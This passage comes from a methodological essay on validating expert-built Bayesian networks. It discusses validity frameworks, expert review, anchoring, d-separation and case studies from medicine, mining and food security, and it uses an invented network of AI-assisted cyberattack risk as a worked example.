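1.5⁶ ≈ 11.4

This would raise someone's confidence in the network from 50% to 92%. A single failure counts against the network by a factor of 0.4 / 0.1 = 4, which more than cancels three passes.

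This calculation depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Suppose the same small panel answers all six questions, and anyone who approves of the structure also approves of everything else. The six passes then provide no more evidence than one, and the undecided person should go no higher than 60%. Adding up answers from overlapping groups of experts would overstate the evidence.

The weak point of the example is that its pass rates are invented. Pitchforth and Mengersen don't estimate how often good and bad networks pass each test, and they leave formalising and quantifying many of the tests to future work. Without such rates, two validators can reasonably disagree about how much confidence the same answers justify.

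Adding up evidence can also let many small successes hide one serious failure. Rae and colleagues' maturity levels avoid this because a single serious flaw keeps an analysis at a low level. A user of the 24 questions could apply the same rule by deciding in advance which failures would make the network unfit for its purpose. The questions do not help with that decision, because none of them concerns the network's purpose.

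### Overlapping categories and predictions without outcomes

The boundary between concurrent and convergent validity is unclear. Pitchforth and Mengersen describe both, in psychometrics, as depending on a comparison between two theoretically related measures in the same sample of people. In their version for networks, concurrent validity involves matching sections of "theoretically related" networks, while convergent validity can involve a network from a "theoretically similar" domain. A validator who has found one other network of AI-assisted attacks could list it under either heading, but listing it under both would count the same evidence twice.

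A workable distinction is to use concurrent validity for sections that represent the same thing and convergent validity for the general resemblance between two systems. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), which proposes the framework for future research on Bayesian networks of AI-assisted cyberattacks, instead describes concurrent validity as a correlation between a network's outputs and other measures of risk, such as the results of exercises in which a friendly team attacks a system. That is closer to the psychologists' meaning. Two reports could therefore both claim high concurrent validity based on quite different tests.

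Similarity is also harder to measure between networks than between psychological tests. A psychologist can give two tests to several hundred people and calculate how closely the scores agree. A validator usually has one network and only one or two others to compare it with, so there is no obvious scale for similarity. Two diagrams might share 80% of their arrows but differ in the one that determines the forecast.

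Discriminant validity is even harder to interpret. Even a very bad airport network would differ from a model of students' progress through school, so passing that test provides almost no evidence of validity. Pitchforth and Mengersen advise comparing the network with models from distant subjects first, then from closer ones, until the comparison comes from a field very close to the one used for convergent validity. Ideally, the network would differ from that close comparison in every respect, but neighbouring systems often share real mechanisms. Arriving and departing passengers both queue at counters and wait for staff, so a network of arriving passengers that had nothing in common with a good network of departing passengers would be suspicious.

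For the last discriminant question, they suggest a version of the Turing test from system dynamics. The validator shows experts the original network among several altered versions and asks them to choose the correct one. This tests whether experts recognise the original as the best account of the system. If the whole profession shares a mistake, the experts may choose a version that contains it.

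The broadest category is predictive validity. People ordinarily test a prediction by waiting for the outcome or by using cases the forecaster has not seen. Pitchforth and Mengersen include such tests, but they also accept comparison with a hypothetical model, which might come from case studies or formal walkthroughs. They therefore argue that a lack of data does not rule out testing for predictive validity. Their example is a study of delays in construction projects, in which researchers used case studies to build alternative networks for comparison.

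Agreement between a network and a hypothesis shows that the two are consistent, which supports the coherence claim. Comparing them can also expose errors, but it doesn't test the network's predictions against outcomes. Suppose a validator of the invented network expects no catastrophe in a year without an attack. The network gives the same result because the expert entered a zero in that row of the table. If an accident with AI could also cause a catastrophe, the network would pass this test even though both it and the hypothesis are wrong.

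Some hypothetical comparisons are much stronger than this because the right answer is certain. If no passengers arrive at an airport, the network must give a probability of 1 that the airport processes no passengers. In this scheme, "predictive validity" can cover agreement with logic, with someone's expectations and with observed outcomes, so a report would be clearer if it separated the three.

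Pitchforth and Mengersen call the framework a starting point and say it is not comprehensive. They mainly wanted to establish that people can and should test an expert-built network by means other than its fit to data or its builders' approval. The table serves that aim well because validators can use it to show which parts of a network they have examined, and an empty cell is hard to overlook. However, it does not provide a way to judge how strong the evidence in a filled cell is.

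### The record of use

The 2013 paper used the airport network for illustrations and left the full application for later. Pitchforth, Wu and Mengersen (2014) carried it out in *Applying a validation framework to a working airport terminal model*. Two of the three had devised the framework, so this was not an independent trial. Airports are also a favourable setting because people can time queues and count the passengers in them.

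*What is an expert?* (Caley, O'Leary and colleagues, 2013) applies the seven kinds of validity to a problem in another field, measuring the expertise of taxonomists (the biologists who describe and classify species). The team, which included Mengersen, was using taxonomists' judgments to estimate how many species live on the world's coral reefs. For many groups of animals, only one or a few specialists were available, so it would help to know how much weight to give each person's estimate.

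Three taxonomists and three of the researchers agreed on a structure. Eighteen basic nodes, such as success in winning grants and the number of species descriptions published, feed through intermediate nodes into a final node for taxonomic expertise. Four other senior taxonomists then independently gave each node a weight between 0 and 1. The researchers turned these weights into conditional probability tables with a simple rule. If a node has two parents, A and B, with weights w_A and w_B, and only A is high, then:

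P(node is high) = w_A / (w_A + w_B)

With weights of 0.6 and 0.2, for instance, the probability is 0.75 if only the parent with the larger weight is high, 1 if both parents are high, and 0 if neither is. The four sets of weights produced four networks with the same diagram but different probabilities.

To validate the structure, Caley and colleagues showed it to the four senior taxonomists while collecting the weights. The taxonomists raised no concerns, and the researchers took this as their assessment of nomological, face, content, convergent and discriminant validity. These reviewers had not designed the diagram, which was an advantage. But the only evidence for five of the seven kinds of validity was that the same four people did not object, which is much weaker than a written answer to each question. The study's statisticians assessed concurrent validity when they added the numbers,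 and a wider group of experts in Bayesian statistics and systems modelling reviewed all seven checks.

To test predictive validity, the researchers invented seven taxonomists, ranging from a doctoral student to the best in the world, and scored each on the 18 basic criteria. All four networks ranked these cases in broadly the expected order, although the real taxonomists had disagreed about some of the weights. For example, their weights for the geographic reach of a person's studies ranged from 0.2 to 0.8.

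Some of this success was inevitable because, under the researchers' rule, a person's final rating is a weighted average of their scores. The best taxonomist in the world had the maximum score on every criterion, so any set of weights would have put that person first. The early-career researcher scored at least as high as the doctoral student on all 18 criteria, so could never have ranked below the student. These comparisons could have revealed a programming error, but not an error in the weights.

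The most informative case was a late-career taxonomist who had published a lot of poor work. The criteria conflicted, and the four networks disagreed more about this person than about any other. Caley and colleagues suggest that there are many ways to do poor work and that the model did not capture them adequately. They propose testing this with a more varied set of invented cases. They did not compare ratings of real taxonomists with those taxonomists' later accuracy, which would have tested prediction in the usual sense.

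Modellers can cite the framework without using all of it. *Systems Modelling of the Socio-Technical Aspects of Residential Electricity Use* presents a network of peak electricity demand and cites Pitchforth and Mengersen for the meaning of validity. Its modellers checked that the probabilities were consistent, looked at whether the network behaved broadly as expected, and had industry partners review it in workshops. These checks are reasonable but leave much of the table empty.

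*Assessing Serious Spinal Pathology Using Bayesian Network Decision Support* applied fewer kinds of test to a medical network, but more demanding ones. Five spinal experts who had not helped build the network explored its structure and commented on missing or inappropriate variables and connections. The researchers also ran the network on patient cases with known outcomes and compared its predictions with those outcomes. These tests are more convincing than the ones for the taxonomists' network, even though that study covered all seven kinds of validity, because they used independent reviewers and real outcomes.

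Many modellers do not validate their networks. For *Bayesian Networks in Environmental Risk Assessment*, Kaikkonen, Parviainen and colleagues (2020) searched two large databases of scientific literature, found 497 records and analysed 72 studies in detail. They report that a "high portion" of the studies did not validate their networks. An earlier review of environmental modelling found the same. Among the studies that did, the most common method was comparison with existing models, followed by sensitivity analysis (measuring how much the output changes with the inputs) and cross-validation (testing a model on data held back from its construction).

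Even these counts overstate how much validation was done, because most of the studies with a sensitivity analysis used it to find the main causes of a risk, not to check the model. More than 30% of the studies did not explain how they had divided variables into states, and many did not identify their experts or say how they had chosen them, so an outside reviewer could not answer several of the 24 questions about those networks. Software may be part of the problem. According to *BARD* (2020), which describes a technique for building networks in groups, common packages help people validate a network against data but do little to support structured expert validation beyond letting them try "what if" scenarios.

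### An engineering approach and an assurance approach

*Network Engineering for Complex Belief Networks* (Mahoney and Laskey, 1996) describes an older scheme for a collection of linked military networks. The networks had to infer from observations what kind of unit was at a location, how long it would stay and where it would go next. Most had a hundred or more nodes. The team built small prototypes, evaluated them and used what they learned to plan the next version.

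The team evaluated the networks in three ways. In an elicitation review, experts rechecked all the definitions, independence assumptions and probabilities for inconsistencies. In an importance analysis, the team calculated how much each piece of evidence would change the network's probabilities for a chosen variable. When that variable was how long a Scud missile battery would stay in place, the battery's current activity had an importance of 36 and precipitation only 2. Experts examined these rankings, and the team corrected the inconsistencies the experts found. In case-based evaluation, the experts judged the network's conclusions in specified scenarios.

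The scenarios' coverage is the share of possible cases that they test. In the invented network, C, A and F can each be true, false or unknown, which gives 3³ = 27 cases for a forecast of H, few enough to check by hand. With 20 such variables there are about 3.5 billion. Mahoney and Laskey recommend testing a mixture of typical, infrequent and unanticipated cases. The unusual cases matter most for a network about catastrophes, but Mahoney and Laskey warn that experts may find them hard to judge.

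Their approach conflicts with the advice to leave behaviour until last. They found that running even a very simple prototype helped the modellers understand the subject and the experts understand how inference works in a network. If the team had waited until the structure was final, it would have learned this too late to use it easily. The two positions are compatible if modellers run early versions to find mistakes and count only tests of the finished network as evidence of its validity.

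The two schemes also differ in what they call validation. Mahoney and Laskey use the word only for testing whether a system meets the operational need it was designed for, and they say such testing was not yet feasible for their networks. Pitchforth and Mengersen would count much of the same work as evidence of face, content or predictive validity. Mahoney and Laskey's more cautious usage is less likely to mislead a commander who has to rely on the result. They also insist that evaluators should look for problems on which the system fails rather than try to show that it works. A team filling in a table of validities could easily forget this, since every favourable answer makes its model look stronger.

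*The Assurance of Bayesian Networks for Mission Critical Systems* (Douthwaite, 2018), a doctoral thesis at the University of York, starts from safety engineering, where assurance means giving people justified confidence that a system is fit for a critical role. It sets verification and validation objectives for each part of the whole system around a network, including its data, algorithms, technology and operation. Someone using only the 24 questions could approve a good network and miss a fault in the software that runs it.

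To decide how much testing is enough, Douthwaite's thesis also assigns a criticality index to each model and variable, based on its influence and on how severe the consequences of an error would be. Higher criticality calls for more objectives and stronger evidence. Douthwaite applies the method to a case study of a medical system with a diagnostic network, but notes that there was no published work on using such systems in directly safety-critical roles, so the method had no operating record to support it.

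Proportionality would be useful for any network with more numbers than its validators have time to check. In the invented network, doubling the probability of an attack when C is true, from 0.10 to 0.20, raises the yearly risk from 0.37% to 0.68%. Doubling the probability when C is false, from 0.02 to 0.04, raises it only to 0.42%. A validator with time for one more interview should use it to check the first number, although both belong in the same column of Pitchforth and Mengersen's table. But this calculation uses the network's own structure and probabilities, so it can direct attention only to what is already in the model. An accident without an attacker has no node in the invented network, so it would receive no criticality index.

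## Having experts review the network's content

Someone who knows the subject might notice that the invented network has no node for accidents, an omission that calculation alone cannot reveal. Expert review is therefore the main source of evidence for face validity (whether the network looks right) and content validity (whether it covers its subject). But "experts reviewed the network" can mean that they searched it for faults or that they only glanced at it and approved it.

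### Running the review

The reviewers should not have helped build the network, and together they should know every part of its subject. For the invented network, the validator might invite someone who studies attackers, someone who runs defences and someone who investigates industrial accidents.

Before they see the network, the reviewers learn only what the outcome node means and what the network is for. Each reviewer, working alone, lists the variables they would expect and draws the arrows between them. The validator then compares the lists with the network. The builders have to add any cause that several reviewers named but the network lacks, or justify leaving it out, and they have to justify keeping any node that nobody named.

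The overlap between the lists also gives a rough estimate of how many causes no reviewer listed. Suppose one reviewer lists 12 causes, another lists 10, and 8 causes appear on both lists. The second reviewer found 8 of the first one's 12, or two-thirds. If she found the same share of all relevant causes, there are about 10 / (2/3) = 15. The combined lists contain 14, so about one is missing. This assumes that the reviewers work independently, but people with the same training tend to miss the same things, so the true number is probably higher.

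Next, the reviewers examine the structure with the numbers hidden and comment on each node and arrow. They then review the states. A good test is to describe a few borderline events and see whether reviewers put them in the same state, such as whether they agree on what counts as a "large" attack. They review the probabilities last, and should write down their own estimate for a row before they see the network's. In a large network, they will have time only for the rows that most affect the outcome.

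The validator records every reviewer's answers before the reviewers discuss them, then logs each proposed change, the reason for it, whether the builders accepted it and how it altered the forecast. Without these records, readers cannot tell how thoroughly the experts reviewed the model before approving it.

### Contamination and anchoring

Criterion contamination can make a review look better than it is. It arises when experts review their own work, since those who supplied a probability of 0.30 will probably find 0.30 reasonable. It can also arise indirectly, when outside reviewers trained with the builders or rely on the same few papers. A validator can look for contamination by asking builders and outsiders the same questions. If the builders approve nearly everything and the outsiders do not, the builders' approval is weak evidence that the network is sound. Indirect contamination is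 harder to detect because the outsiders approve too.

Anchoring means relying too heavily on the first piece of information one receives. A reviewer who starts from a finished diagram tends to comment on the arrows in it and may never think about what is missing, so the review typically produces many small corrections and few new nodes. Reviewers' probability estimates also cluster around the network's. To check for this, the validator can show half the panel a copy with one number changed. If reviewers who see 0.30 suggest about 0.3 and reviewers who see 0.10 suggest about 0.1, their answers are weak evidence of the true value.

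Some fields have only a handful of experts, and if they all help build the network, nobody is left to review it. The validator can reserve one or two as reviewers, though this lowers the network's quality somewhat. The experts can also review each other's work, with the expert on attacks checking the numbers for defences and vice versa. Specialists from neighbouring fields can often judge the structure even if they cannot judge the probabilities. The validator can also check the network against guidelines published by other people. If none of this is possible, the builders can review their own work from a rival's point of view, as Pitchforth and Mengersen suggest, but the result is evidence only for the coherence claim.

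### Five outside reviewers of a spinal network

*Assessing Serious Spinal Pathology Using Bayesian Network Decision Support* documents its review in unusual detail. The network estimates whether a patient with low back pain has a serious condition such as cancer, an infection, a fracture or cauda equina syndrome, in which something presses on the nerves at the base of the spine. Sixteen clinicians began the work, but eight missed a deadline and took no further part. The other eight rated each possible link from 0 to 3, and the researchers drew an arrow where the median rating was high and the ratings were close together. The resulting network had 38 variables, including 11 "judgment factors", the conditions and other influences a clinician has to assess.

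The researchers chose the five outside reviewers for convenience, explained Bayesian networks to them and let them explore and comment on the finished structure online.

To compare their responses with those of the original clinicians, the researchers used Gwet's agreement coefficient 2 (AC2). Like other such coefficients, it corrects for chance:

coefficient = (pₐ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₐ is the proportion of judgments on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the proportion on which they would agree by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

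Coefficients differ in how they estimate pₑ, which matters when raters approve almost everything. Suppose two reviewers each object to 5 of 100 arrows, but never to the same ones, so they agree on the other 90. Cohen's kappa, an older coefficient, estimates chance agreement at 0.905 and gives −0.05. Gwet's method estimates it at 0.095 and gives 0.89, which counts as "almost perfect" on the scale the spinal researchers used, even though the reviewers agree on no faults. A high AC2 is therefore good evidence that reviewers broadly accept a network, but weaker evidence that they would find the same errors.

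The table shows the agreement for six conditions alongside results from two other tests. One counts how many signs and risk factors from published guidance the network linked to the condition. The other is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the network rates a random case with the condition above a random case without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Condition | Agreement (AC2) | Published factors included | AUC |
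|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer or other space-occupying lesion | 1.00 | 4 of 6 | 0.96 |
| Nerve root condition | 0.93 | 1 of 7 | 0.59 |
| Inflammatory condition | 0.91 | 4 of 8 | 1.00 |
| Infection | 0.86 | 7 of 9 | 0.60 |
| Cauda equina syndrome | 0.85 | 5 of 7 | 0.96 |
| Fracture | 0.34 | 2 of 10 | 0.70 |

Agreement on the other five judgment factors was at least 0.95, except for "irritability of pain", which scored 0.68 because the term confused people.

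The review worked well for fracture. The network linked fractures to bladder and bowel problems, which the published guidance did not list as signs of fracture, and had no link to severe pain or a history of cancer. The outside experts objected to this structure. The researchers then checked recordings of the original discussions and found that the clinicians had distinguished fractures caused by injury from those caused by disease, but the distinction was missing from the final network.

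The review failed for nerve root conditions. Agreement was 0.93, although the network did little better than guessing and a comparison with national guidelines found that it included only one of their seven factors. The original clinicians had named all seven early on, then dropped six while concentrating on more serious conditions. The researchers asked the reviewers for missing factors, but the reviewers reached no consensus on any addition. The researchers suggest that this reflects how hard the conditions are to assess. Anchoring could also explain it, and asking each reviewer to list factors before seeing the network would have helped to tell the two explanations apart.

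For infection, reviewers approved of the network's connections, and the network included most of the published factors, but the AUC was only 0.60. The researchers point out that infections share symptoms with other conditions and have rare risk factors. The reviewers had examined only the network's structure, so its probabilities could have been wrong despite their approval. Across the six conditions, the rank correlation between agreement and AUC is close to zero, though six is too few to draw a general conclusion.

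The case test also has weaknesses. Sixteen of the 19 starting cases came from a framework by Finucane and colleagues (2020), which also supplied the list of published factors for four of the conditions, so the two tests overlap. The researchers described the cases as having known outcomes, but they also created variations by adding symptoms and had a third party assess them. Invented patients have no outcomes to observe, so the labels for those variations had to come from clinical judgment. The perfect score for inflammatory conditions rests on very few cases. AUC measures only ranking, so it would be the same if every probability were ten times too high.

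### Two less demanding reviews

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Human reliability assessment of intelligent coal mine hoist system*, modelled the mistakes operators make when running the lift in a mine shaft. Four experts chose probabilities from a seven-grade verbal scale, which the researchers converted into numbers. They sensibly recruited four new people for the review, two hoist operators and two mine-safety academics, because the first four were unlikely to disagree with one another. The new reviewers agreed that the nodes and connections largely matched their experience. Sun and colleagues report no measure of agreement, no objections and no changes.

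Reviewers might have raised an objection if they had asked which state each probability referred to. One published table gives a 97% probability that the operator's task is complex and a 96% probability that the workload is high. The later analysis of what causes failures starts from 3% and 4% for these two factors, and both figures rise when an operator fails. By the table's labels, these are the probabilities that the task is simple and the workload is low, so a failure would make both more likely. The labels are probably the wrong way round, though perhaps only in the paper and not in the network itself.

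In *Assessing the impact of AI-enabled BIM digital twins on construction risks*, Albtoush, Aldiabat Al-Btoosh and colleagues (2026) collected estimates from 600 people in the Jordanian building industry. Their network forecasts how digital models of buildings, combined with AI, would affect delays and costs. They drew an arrow between two variables where more than 60% of respondents saw a direct influence. Five senior experts then made minor adjustments to the draft. Later, five senior experts from outside the original survey reviewed the final structure and key probability tables, and found both plausible. Albtoush and colleagues do not state whether these were the same five people who adjusted the draft. If they were, they were partly approving their own changes.

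Unlike the spinal reviewers, this panel looked at probabilities as well as structure, but the researchers report neither a measure of agreement nor any resulting change. The pooled estimates put the probability of a long delay at 0.78 under current practice and 0.09 if builders fully adopt AI that tracks progress on site. The researchers call the lower figure an optimistic upper bound on the benefit, and warn that their recruitment may have favoured people keen on digital tools. Reviewers who shared that enthusiasm would not have corrected the optimism. A demanding reviewer would also have questioned a mismatch between the diagram and the published formula for delay. The diagram has arrows to delay from intermediate causes such as coordination and the speed of decisions, but the formula has no term for them. It multiplies the pooled estimate by factors for training, client demand and organisational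 readiness.

### Showing experts what their numbers imply

An expert can accept every arrow and probability table in a network and still reject what they jointly imply. *Examination of Bayesian Belief Network for Safety Assessment of Nuclear Computer-based Systems* (Littlewood, Strigini and colleagues, 1998) proposed a review based on this possibility. The paper's 28-node network helps an assessor judge whether the specification for a reactor's safety computer is adequate. Its main output has five states, from "awful" to "wonderful".

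They entered 15 sets of evidence, ordered roughly from least to most favourable, and plotted the resulting probabilities. An expert would expect the bad states to become steadily less likely. But when the manufacturer's checking improved from "unsatisfactory" to "good", the probability of "awful" jumped from 15% to 46% before falling again. Littlewood and colleagues argue that such a spike would lead the expert to recheck the tables. Either a table contains an error, or the expert's beliefs have a consequence the expert had not noticed.

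In this case the spike may be defensible. In the network, "awful" means a specification with obvious problems, and "unsatisfactory" means one whose problems are hard to identify. Better checking could make existing problems more obvious. The combined probability of the two states fell only from 99.8% to 99.5%. An expert might therefore keep the tables and rename the states.

Software could search for such reversals automatically, but it would find only violations of rules that someone had specified. People looking at a graph can also notice surprising results that no rule covers. For readers comfortable with algebra, Littlewood and colleagues also derived formulas that show how each output depends on chosen table entries.

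They separate three things that a review might establish: that the network captures what the expert originally believed, that the expert still believes it after seeing its consequences, and that the network matches the real world. Feedback helps with the first two. They left the third outside their study, which illustrates the method but does not test whether it makes forecasts more accurate. Experts may also revise their numbers until the output matches their first intuition, even where that intuition was wrong. The log of changes should therefore give a reason for each revision other than that the result looked odd.

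### Reviewing in a group

Experts can also review each other's work as they build the network. *BARD* describes an online system that adapts the Delphi method, in which people give their judgments anonymously, see what others think and then revise. Each participant first attempts a step alone, such as choosing variables or drawing arrows. They can see other people's versions and join the discussion of that step only after sharing their own attempt. Participants use pseudonyms so that rank has less influence, and a facilitator assembles the group's network.

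The private attempt guards against anchoring, and the pseudonyms guard against groupthink (the tendency of groups to agree too soon). Participants found the fixed rounds of traditional Delphi slow, so the designers let people move on when they liked and see each other's work directly. The designers acknowledge that this change may bring back some of the biases, and they had not compared the two versions experimentally.

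The designers count group deliberation as a form of validation. Deliberation can expose disagreements, but it does not replace outside review, because the people deliberating also built the network and would not catch a cause they had all overlooked.

Two experiments tested whether the system improves reasoning. In the first, 29 people used a version without the group features and 30 used ordinary office software, after general training in reasoning. Raters who did not know which method each person had used gave the system users' reports substantially higher scores. In the second, groups of up to eight outperformed individuals who had other reasoning tools. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison cannot separate the effect of the system from the effect of working in a group. Dropout was also uneven. Of the 198 people in groups, 145 took part in all five weeks, but only 23 of the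 44 people working alone finished. The test problems also had correct answers that raters could use for marking, which a panel reviewing a forecast of catastrophe would not have.

In one of the system's training problems, a swimmer fails two drug tests, which raises the probability that she cheated to 96%. She then turns out to have taken a permitted medicine that can trigger a positive result, and the probability falls to 49%. A group that left the medicine out of its diagram could not have made that correction.

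### A probability of zero

The invented network has a gap of this kind, because its expert gave catastrophe a probability of zero in any year without an attack. No evidence can raise a zero in a table. Littlewood and colleagues used zeros in several of their first-draft tables, so two superficial reports and two average ones were enough for their network to give a probability of 1 that a requirements document was poor.

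Suppose a reviewer asks the expert to imagine that a catastrophe has happened and nobody yet knows why. In the network, the probability that someone attacked is then 100%. If investigators ruled out an attack, the network could not represent what had happened, and standard software would reject the evidence as impossible. The expert had not meant to claim that only an attack could cause a catastrophe. She had been thinking about attacks and had filled in the remaining row without considering accidents.

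The builders can repair the network in three ways. If it is only about attacks, they can keep the zero and rename the outcome "catastrophe caused by an attack". They can replace the zero with a small number, which allows for other causes without specifying them. Or they can add a node for a serious AI accident, with an arrow to H and an arrow from C, because more capable systems may cause worse accidents.

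Take the third repair, again with invented numbers. The yearly probability of a serious accident is 0.05 if C is true and 0.005 if it is false, and an accident in a year without an attack leads to catastrophe with probability 0.1. For simplicity, the rows for years with an attack stay as they were. The accidents add:

0.2 × 0.90 × 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.98 × 0.005 × 0.1 = 0.0009 + 0.0004 = 0.0013

The yearly risk rises from 0.37% to 0.50%. After an unexplained catastrophe, the probability that someone had attacked is now 74%. The two precautions also reduce the total risk by less, if neither has any effect on accidents. Deterrence now cuts it by 30% instead of 43%, and better defences cut it by 29% instead of 40%. Deterrence still ranks first, so the ranking claim holds for these two programmes, but anyone relying on the size of the reductions would have expected too much. A programme to prevent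 accidents is now worth considering, although the old network would have shown no benefit from it.

The log should record the question, the new node, the source of its probabilities and its effects on the forecast. The reviewers who proposed the node and supplied its numbers have helped build the network, so other people will have to review that part.

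## Checking the structure against domain knowledge

Reviewers tend to comment on the arrows in a network, but a missing arrow is also an assumption. It means that two variables are independent once certain others are known. Wilkerson and Smith (2018), in *Customised Structural Elicitation*, point out that experts more naturally attach meaning to arrows, and that those without statistical training do not naturally read independences from a diagram. The validator therefore has to work out which independences the missing arrows imply and ask experts about them in plain words.

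### Reading independences from a diagram

The rule for finding these independences is d-separation, which depends on how the arrows meet along each route between two variables.

In a chain, one variable affects another through a third. In the original four-node network, before reviewers added accidents, AI capability (C) affects catastrophe (H) only through attacks (A) and failing defences (F). Someone who knows A and F learns nothing more about H from C.

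Effects that share a cause tend to occur together, as attacks (A) and failing defences (F) do because of C. Once C is known, A and F are independent in the network.

Two causes of the same effect become related when someone learns about the effect. In the repaired network, which has a node for accidents, attacks and accidents are unrelated at any given level of AI capability. After an unexplained catastrophe, the network gives a 74% probability that someone attacked. If investigators then discover a serious AI accident, that probability falls to 11%, because the accident could explain the catastrophe by itself.

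Two variables are d-separated if every route between them is blocked. Knowing the middle variable blocks a route through a chain or a common cause. A common effect blocks a route unless that effect or one of its consequences is known.

Tracing every route is laborious in a large diagram, so Wilkerson and Smith describe an equivalent procedure:

1. Keep only the variables in the question and their ancestors, meaning all the nodes from which arrows lead to them.
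2. Draw a line between any two nodes that share a child.
3. Replace the arrows with plain lines.
4. Delete the variables whose values are known.

If a path still connects the two variables, the diagram allows them to be dependent. For example, checking whether A and F are independent given C starts with dropping H, which is not an ancestor of A, F or C. Deleting C then leaves no path between A and F, so they are independent given C. If H is also known, it stays in the diagram, and the second step joins its parents, A and F, so they can be dependent.

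*On the Logic of Causal Models* (2013) reports a proof that d-separation finds all the independences that follow from the judgments the expert gave when building the diagram, and no others. The proof does not show whether those judgments are true.

### Turning missing arrows into questions

The invented network lacks two possible arrows, one between A and F and one between C and H. A validator could ask about them like this:

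- Suppose you already know how capable AI is. Would news of a large attack change your estimate of whether the defences would fail?
- Suppose you know that someone attacked and the defences failed. Would learning how capable AI is change your estimate of the chance of catastrophe?

A security expert might well answer yes to both, because attackers look for weak targets and a more capable system could do more damage once it is past the defences. The second answer would require an arrow from C to H. If the probability of catastrophe after a successful attack stayed at 0.5 when C is true but dropped to 0.1 otherwise, the yearly risk would fall only slightly, from 0.37% to 0.34%.

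Wilkerson and Smith give an example based on meetings with experts on food insecurity in the United States. In their diagram, government benefits and disposable income both affect food insecurity, which affects long-term health. There is no arrow between benefits and income, which raises the question of whether knowing a neighbourhood's disposable income helps predict its level of benefits. This could remind an expert that income determines who is eligible for benefits, so the diagram needs an arrow from income to benefits. Someone who checked only the existing arrows could easily miss this, because those arrows are all reasonable.

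Large networks imply far too many independences to ask about them all. *Sensitivity and robustness analysis in Bayesian networks with the bnmonitor R package* (2021) explains that a network of n variables rests on n − 1 independence statements, which imply the others. In principle, checking those is enough. But the builders have probably considered them already, and an expert can accept each one and still reject something they jointly imply, so it is worth searching for surprising implications.

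### Thirty-four questions about food in rural South Africa

Eyre, House and colleagues (2021) carried out such a search in *Bayesian belief network modelling of household food security in rural South Africa*. They worked in Agincourt, a poor area near the border with Mozambique where researchers survey every household each year. Residents on a community advisory group had told them that hunger was widespread and that nobody knew which intervention would help.

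The network has 15 variables, including employment, water access, refugee status and use of wild foods. Its outcome is food security, which here means that a household had enough to eat over the past year. The researchers used a literature search to decide which variables could affect which others, and put food security last.

In October 2016, members of the advisory group supplied the arrows. For each variable, they imagined a household for which they knew all but one of the earlier variables, and considered whether learning the missing one would change their expectations. Their interview answers were therefore direct judgments about independence.

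The finished diagram implied more than 8,000 independences, which the researchers reduced to 34 questions in three steps. First, they kept only statements about a single pair of variables, given some set of others. Then they chose those where independence seemed counter-intuitive. Finally, for each remaining pair, they used the statement with the fewest known variables, because it was the easiest to imagine.

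In March 2017, a new panel from the same advisory group judged 11 of the independences false, left 2 unanswered and accepted the other 21. The first panel had thought that the gender of the household head affected nothing else in the network, but the new panel disagreed. It also thought that Mozambican refugees could no longer be distinguished from South Africans, and that age and education affect people's willingness to farm, forage and claim welfare.

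The panel rejected about a third of the statements it judged, so Eyre and colleagues are generous in calling the structure "quite robust" on this evidence. However, they deliberately picked doubtful statements, so the share of false ones among all 8,000 could be much lower. One missing arrow can also make several independences false, so the 11 rejections may come from only a few mistakes. Tracing each rejection to a gap in the diagram and repairing it would show whether they do, but Eyre and colleagues report no such revision.

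When researchers choose questions by what surprises them, the panel never sees an independence that seems natural to the researchers but would seem absurd to residents. *Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026) describes a method that instead chooses the question expected to narrow down the plausible diagrams the most. In experiments on simulated and biological data, the method found the right arrows with fewer questions. It starts from a range of diagrams that fit some data, so it is less useful to builders who have no data.

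### Expert approval and forecasting performance

Eyre and colleagues also used an algorithm to learn two structures from the records of 11,739 households, one without the experts' diagram and one starting from it. They estimated the probabilities for these two networks and the experts' own from the same records, so the comparison tests the experts' structure without depending on their ability to supply probabilities.

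The study used tenfold cross-validation. It divided the households into ten groups, estimated the probabilities from nine, forecast food insecurity in the tenth, and repeated this for each group. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened, so lower is better. For the two information rewards, higher is better. A positive Bayesian information reward means the network forecasts better than giving every household the average rate of food insecurity.

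| Source of the structure | Brier score | Information reward | Bayesian information reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.1321 | 0.3908 | −1.9004 |
| Data | 0.0851 | 0.5577 | −0.0270 |
| Data, starting from the experts' structure | 0.0846 | 0.5590 | 0.0057 |

In a test sample for which Eyre and colleagues published counts, about 10% of households were food insecure. Forecasting that rate for every household would give a Brier score of about 0.087. The experts' network did much worse than this, although a new panel had accepted most of the independences it was asked about. Only the combined structure did better than the constant forecast, by a small margin.

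The comparison was somewhat unfair to the experts, because the algorithm had learned its structures from all the households, including those later used for testing. In a separate test, the researchers learned the structures from 90% of the households and classified the remaining 1,175. The experts' network classified 55% correctly, the data-learned network 53% and the combined network 58%. The experts' network identified 79 of the 113 food-insecure households, slightly more than the others.

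The experts' network ranked households about as well as the other networks but gave them inaccurate probabilities. Figures in the study's sensitivity analysis imply that it put the overall rate of food insecurity at about 28%, nearly three times the observed rate. This is probably because the experts drew many more arrows than the algorithm, so their probability tables had many rows with few or no households. The estimation method adds one imaginary household to each state in every row, which gives each state in an empty two-state row a probability of 50%. If this explanation is right, the experts' arrows may be sound but too numerous for the amount of data. The network would then fail to support claims about absolute risk but still have some value for ranking households.

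Expert approval was a poor guide to the accuracy of this network's probabilities. It might still help in choosing between structures, but the study could not test this because the panel reviewed only one of the three.

Even good forecasts would not have proved that the arrows were causal. The experts' network and the network learned from data both implied that more employment makes households less food secure, which conflicts with studies of real interventions. The combined network did not imply this. Eyre and colleagues treat the difference as very indirect evidence for the combined network, because the interventions took place in different countries and some had no proper controls.

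### A missing common cause

Independence questions can also reveal that a variable is missing. Suppose the builders of the invented network had left out C, but had correctly estimated how often attacks happen and how often the defences would fail. With no arrow between A and F, this rival network treats them as independent, which gives the lower yearly risk mentioned earlier:

P(H) = 0.036 × (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.01) = 0.036 × 0.059 = 0.0021

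| Probability | With C | Without C |
|---|---|---|
| An attack | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Defences would fail | 10% | 10% |
| Both in the same year | 0.68% | 0.36% |
| Defences would fail, given an attack | 19% | 10% |
| Catastrophe | 0.37% | 0.21% |

A reviewer who checks only the first two rows will see no difference between the networks. The validator can expose the error by asking whether news of an attack would make the reviewer more worried about the defences, because the rival network implies that it should not.

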